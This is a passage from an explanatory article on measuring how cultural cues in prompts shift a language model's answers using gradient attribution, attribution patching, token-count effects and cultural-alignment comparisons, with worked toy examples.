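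| Feature | "Golfing" | "Cooking" |
|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.26 |

The city contributed most to the model's prediction of golf, while the male name and pronoun both made cooking less likely. These attributions are close to cue-level scores for a place and a name, and "Palm Coast" is scored as one unit even though it has at least two tokens. However, the example uses a single prompt and no placebos, so it can't show whether replacing "Dave" with any other word would have had a similar effect.

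With one fixed replacement for each of the five features, there are only 32 combinations, so an analyst could run them all and get exact Shapley values. IG becomes attractive when a profile has dozens of details, because each added detail doubles the number of combinations but not the number of IG steps. IG still needs a baseline profile with the same number of tokens, though.

### What a zero baseline measures

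If the analyst uses zeros instead of the neutral prompt as the baseline, every token can receive a score. Suppose the target score for the zero baseline is −0.3. The token scores must then add up to 2.2 for the Japan prompt and 1.5 for the placebo prompt.

| Tokens | Neutral baseline, Japan prompt | Zero baseline, Japan prompt | Zero baseline, placebo prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two words that differ | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
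| "pumpkin" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

"From Japan" now scores 0.6. This is the phrase's contribution to the whole prediction, alongside the question and the instructions, and it doesn't contradict the 1.5. But it is the wrong score for measuring what changes when a user mentions Japan.

Subtracting the placebo doesn't solve the problem, because the difference between the two-word scores is 0.5 and the true excess is 0.7. The missing 0.2 is in the score of "pumpkin", which contributes more when the prompt mentions Japan. A cue has part of its effect by changing how the model uses other words, and a zero baseline can assign that part to those words.

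A zero baseline may not be neutral. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) describes the ideal baseline for IG as one that leaves the model uncertain, so that the path runs from uncertainty to a confident answer. The analyst can check this by looking at the model's probabilities on the baseline. Both baselines pass in this example, since the model gives "green" a probability of 43% with zeros and 60% with the neutral phrase. The neutral prompt also has the advantage of being text that a user might write.

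### Many cues from one backward pass

Gradients can save a lot of computation when there are many possible cues. Suppose the analyst wants to know what would happen if "Japan" were any of 200 other countries. One backward pass on the Japan prompt gives the gradient $g$ at that position. For a country $w$ with embedding $e_w$, the estimated change is

$$F(w) - F(\text{Japan}) \approx (e_w - e_{\text{Japan}}) \cdot g$$

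The embeddings are already in the model's table, so scoring each additional country takes only a dot product. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured on a short prompt, running 200 countries on 1,000 questions one at a time would take almost four hours, while one forward and one backward pass per question would take under two minutes.

Researchers have used this shortcut for other purposes. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) looks for word changes that lower a model's training loss and scores every candidate word at every position with one matrix multiplication. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compares each token of a reply with a null embedding to estimate how much the token contributed to the reply's reward.

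*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), which studies text classifiers, puts a mask token in the slot and takes the gradient there. All candidates then have the same starting point, and the original word has no advantage. Most next-token models have no mask token, so for a cultural cue the starting point has to be a real word.

The starting word matters because if the score is saturated at "Japan", every replacement will seem to have little effect. Repeating the calculation from a second country, such as France, takes one more forward pass and one more backward pass. Countries whose estimates differ greatly between the two starting points need an exact run.

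### How wrong the estimates can be

Most evidence about these errors comes from attribution patching, which applies the same formula to values inside a model. It estimates the effect of replacing one component's activation with its activation from a different prompt. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component for a pair of prompts.

The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact effects for connections inside a model and found a fairly weak relationship ($R^2$ = 0.27). The estimates were also about twice as large as the exact effects. In one extreme case, the effect rose steeply and then flattened, so the initial slope overstated the total effect.

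Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The error was 15 to 22% when the two prompts differed by swapped names, and 7 to 69% when one prompt contained a random word. Replacing one country with another is more like swapping names, which suggests an error closer to the 15 to 22% range. But the name swaps and random words were tested on different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The error for prompt words could also be larger, because a changed embedding passes through every layer of the model.

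Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature, meaning that the gradient itself changes on the way to the new value. Their correction adds a second-order term:

$$\Delta F \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, or in the embedding if we apply the formula to a prompt, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the first-order estimate for France is −1.1 and the second term is −0.4, the corrected estimate is −1.5. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score, here 0.36. They suggest distrusting an estimate when this score is above 0.3.

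The correction often works well. On name swaps with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when the change was divided into five steps. On the small model Pythia, however, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change was too large for a second-order formula.

For prompt cues, running some replacements exactly is simpler and a better use of computation than adding the second-order term. That term takes at least one extra backward pass for each replacement, while running the prompt with "France" takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The exact results can then be used to judge the remaining estimates.

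Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) describe a procedure for this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They rank the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into equal groups and measure a few from each group exactly. They then use the median error of this sample to correct the estimates for the unmeasured components, and spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of those with the largest estimates.

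The table applies the first part to five invented countries. Each change is relative to the score of 1.9 for Japan.

| Replacement | Estimated change | Exact change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| China | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Kenya | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Mexico | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| France | −1.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

Suppose the analyst runs only Korea, Kenya and France. Their median error is −0.5, and correcting for it changes the estimates for the other two countries to −0.9 for China and −1.4 for Mexico. Mexico's error falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but China's rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The correction helps on average but can still make the estimate for a particular country worse.

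The procedure lowered the average error on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring only the largest estimates exactly. Sampling small estimates as well as large ones also helps with cultural cues, because an analyst who checks only the countries with the largest estimates will never find a country whose strong effect the gradient missed.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on a fact-completion task. If the estimate for "France" were off by about −0.5 on most questions, a few dozen exact runs could correct the average estimate over thousands of questions. But their experiments covered neurons and attention heads, so an analyst would first have to check whether errors for prompt words also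 recur.

### Names that take different numbers of tokens

So far each word has been one token, but names are often split into several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12. A tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

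Tokenizers split names unevenly across groups. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 49.8% of men's names and 25.7% of women's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. The same was true of 64.8% of names associated with White men and 12.1% of names associated with Black women. Large differences by race and gender remained after Nayeem and Rafiei accounted for how common and how long the names were.

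First-order screening compares embeddings position by position, so it works only if the replacement has as many tokens as the original. A screen limited to single-token names would exclude nearly nine in ten of the common names associated with Black women, and the remaining names might not be typical.

Token counts also affect how to pool the scores. Suppose "Emily" is one token that scores 0.6, and "Emilee" is two tokens that score 0.4 and 0.2. Summing the signed scores gives 0.6 for both names, but averaging gives 0.6 for "Emily" and 0.3 for "Emilee". Summing is therefore better for signed scores. It works poorly for gradient norms, which can't cancel, so a name split into four tokens will tend to get a larger total than a name with one.

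With IG, the neutral phrase must have the same number of tokens as the cue. If "from Kazakhstan" takes four tokens and "at home" takes two, every word of the question shifts by two positions. IG then compares "What" with a different word in the baseline, and words that never changed get non-zero scores. The analyst can lengthen the neutral phrase, but has to do so separately for each tokenizer.

Matching token counts doesn't make two names equivalent, and a mismatch may affect results even when no one computes gradients. Nayeem and Rafiei paired 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on race, gender, frequency and length. They read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried" from a middle layer, in prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending. The paired names gave different results in all eight combinations of race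 and gender. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting a name into tokens causes the difference, because single-token names may have appeared more often in the training data. Researchers who compare "Emily" with a rarer name from another group could still mistake such a difference for the effect of ethnicity.

The problem is larger when comparing languages, because the same cue can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. Basu and Chakraborty note that splitting a word spreads its attribution over the pieces. But token counts did not predict how faithful the scores were. GPT-2's tokenizer expands Hindi text 8.1 times and French text 1.8 times, yet attention scores beat random tokens 65.4% of the time in Hindi and only 15.8% in French. Summing over the pieces corrects for the spreading, but an analyst still needs to test faithfulness in each language.

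### Shares and signed totals

Attribution tools often show each token's share of the total, which can be badly misleading for a cultural cue. With the neutral prompt as baseline, the cue's share is always 100%, whether the shift is 1.5 or 0.015, because every other token scores zero. With a zero baseline, the share also depends on the length and wording of the question. In the earlier table, "From Japan" has 27% of the total (0.6 out of 2.2), and a longer question could lower that figure without changing the cue's effect.

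Taking absolute values before adding causes a different error, because it can overstate how much the prediction changed. If "from" scores −0.4 and "Japan" scores 1.9, the cue's signed total is 1.5, but the absolute values add up to 2.3.

Averaging signed scores over questions can hide a cue's effect. "From Japan" might raise the logit difference by 1.5 on one question and lower it by 1.5 on another, for an average of zero. *AtP* avoids this cancellation by averaging absolute values across prompts. That is reasonable for finding components that matter, but random fluctuations no longer cancel either, so even a placebo gets a clearly positive average. For questions with a known local answer, it is better to define every target as the logit of that answer minus the logit of the alternative, so that a positive score always means a move towards the local answer. Where no answer is correct, the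 analyst can compare the average absolute shift for the cue with that for the placebos.

### Overlapping cues

Real prompts often contain several cues to the same culture. Suppose the target score is 0.4 with no cue, 1.7 with only "Osaka", 1.9 with only "Japan" and 2.0 with both. Adding "Japan" to the neutral prompt raises the score by 1.5, but removing it from the full prompt lowers the score by only 0.3. Both differences are correct, but the first measures the effect of "Japan" on its own and the second measures what it adds when "Osaka" is already present. A gradient at the full prompt would probably be closer to the second.

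As with the toy functions for redundant and joint cues, IG divides the total change of 1.6 without showing that the cues overlap. The four runs do show it:

$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{Osaka}) - F(\text{Japan}) + F(\text{neither}) = 2.0 - 1.7 - 1.9 + 0.4 = -1.2$$

A clearly negative result means the cues are partly redundant, and a positive one means each has more effect when the other is present. The prompt's language can be one of the two cues. If the user asks in Japanese, "I am from Japan" may add very little, so a low score for the phrase would not mean that the model ignores nationality.

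### Long answers

The usual target for free-text replies is the log-probability of the whole answer, which both Admoni and colleagues and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. For a cultural cue, this target combines too many effects. Suppose the reply is "In Japan, pumpkins are usually green", and the cue raises its log-probability by 4.0. Perhaps 3.2 of that comes from the words "In Japan", which a model is much more likely to write if the user has mentioned the country. The word "green" may account for only 0.5.

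An analyst can isolate the colour by comparing two replies that differ in one word, "Pumpkins are usually green" and "Pumpkins are usually orange". The target is the difference between their log-probabilities. The words before the colour are the same in both replies, so their contributions cancel exactly. Because the opening is fixed, however, the difference does not capture any influence the cue has on how the model starts its answer.

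Another approach starts with the words that the cue affects. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) studies translations that depend on earlier sentences. It uses gradient scores to explain how the model's predictions for a word differ with and without that context. A cultural study could use the same method to explain how predictions differ between "from Japan" and the neutral phrase. The published scores are norms, which have no sign, so the study would have to restore it.

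If the cue changes the whole course of the reply, the analyst has to let the model write freely and compare samples. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does this without gradients, by measuring how much the distribution of replies changes when a token is changed, relative to the ordinary variation between samples. This method captures changes in content that a fixed answer would miss, but it also captures changes in tone and phrasing, so placebos are still necessary.

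### Large shifts that are not cultural understanding

A large score shows that the model reacts to a cue, but the reaction may still be wrong. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared survey answers from several countries with models' answers, given with and without a system prompt about a particular culture. The table gives distances, so lower values mean more similar answers.

| Model and prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from Japan |
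|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no cultural prompt | 87 | 255 |
| GPT-5, Japan prompt | 318 | 253 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no cultural prompt | 52 | 252 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Japan prompt | 178 | 98 |

The Japan prompt moved GPT-5's answers far from those of the United States but hardly any closer to Japan's. It moved DeepSeek's answers a shorter distance from the United States but much closer to Japan. A score that measured only the size of the shift could easily rank GPT-5 as the more culturally responsive model. GPT-5's answers to the Iran prompt were closer to China's (84) than to Iran's (203), so the model may represent a fairly general difference between Western and non-Western answers.

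The pumpkin question needs a similar check. In the invented data, "from France" gives a target score of 0.3, close to the neutral 0.4, so the model doesn't choose "green" for every foreign user. The score for Korea is 1.6, and the analyst would have to find out whether most pumpkins there are green before deciding whether the score reflects knowledge or a confusion between neighbouring countries. Showing that an answer is right takes evidence from the country itself, because placebos and comparisons with other countries can't establish it.

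### What a study should report

A study that scores cultural cues with prompt gradients should report:

- the wording of every cue, neutral phrase and placebo, with its token count in each tokenizer
- the target score for every prompt, so that readers can calculate the shifts and choose a different control
- the signed total for each cue, next to the average and spread of the placebo shifts, over many questions and both orders of the answer options
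- the baseline and, for IG, the number of steps and the completeness error
- the errors of first-order estimates on a sample of exact runs that includes small estimates as well as large ones
- the share of answers that match local evidence, with and without the cue
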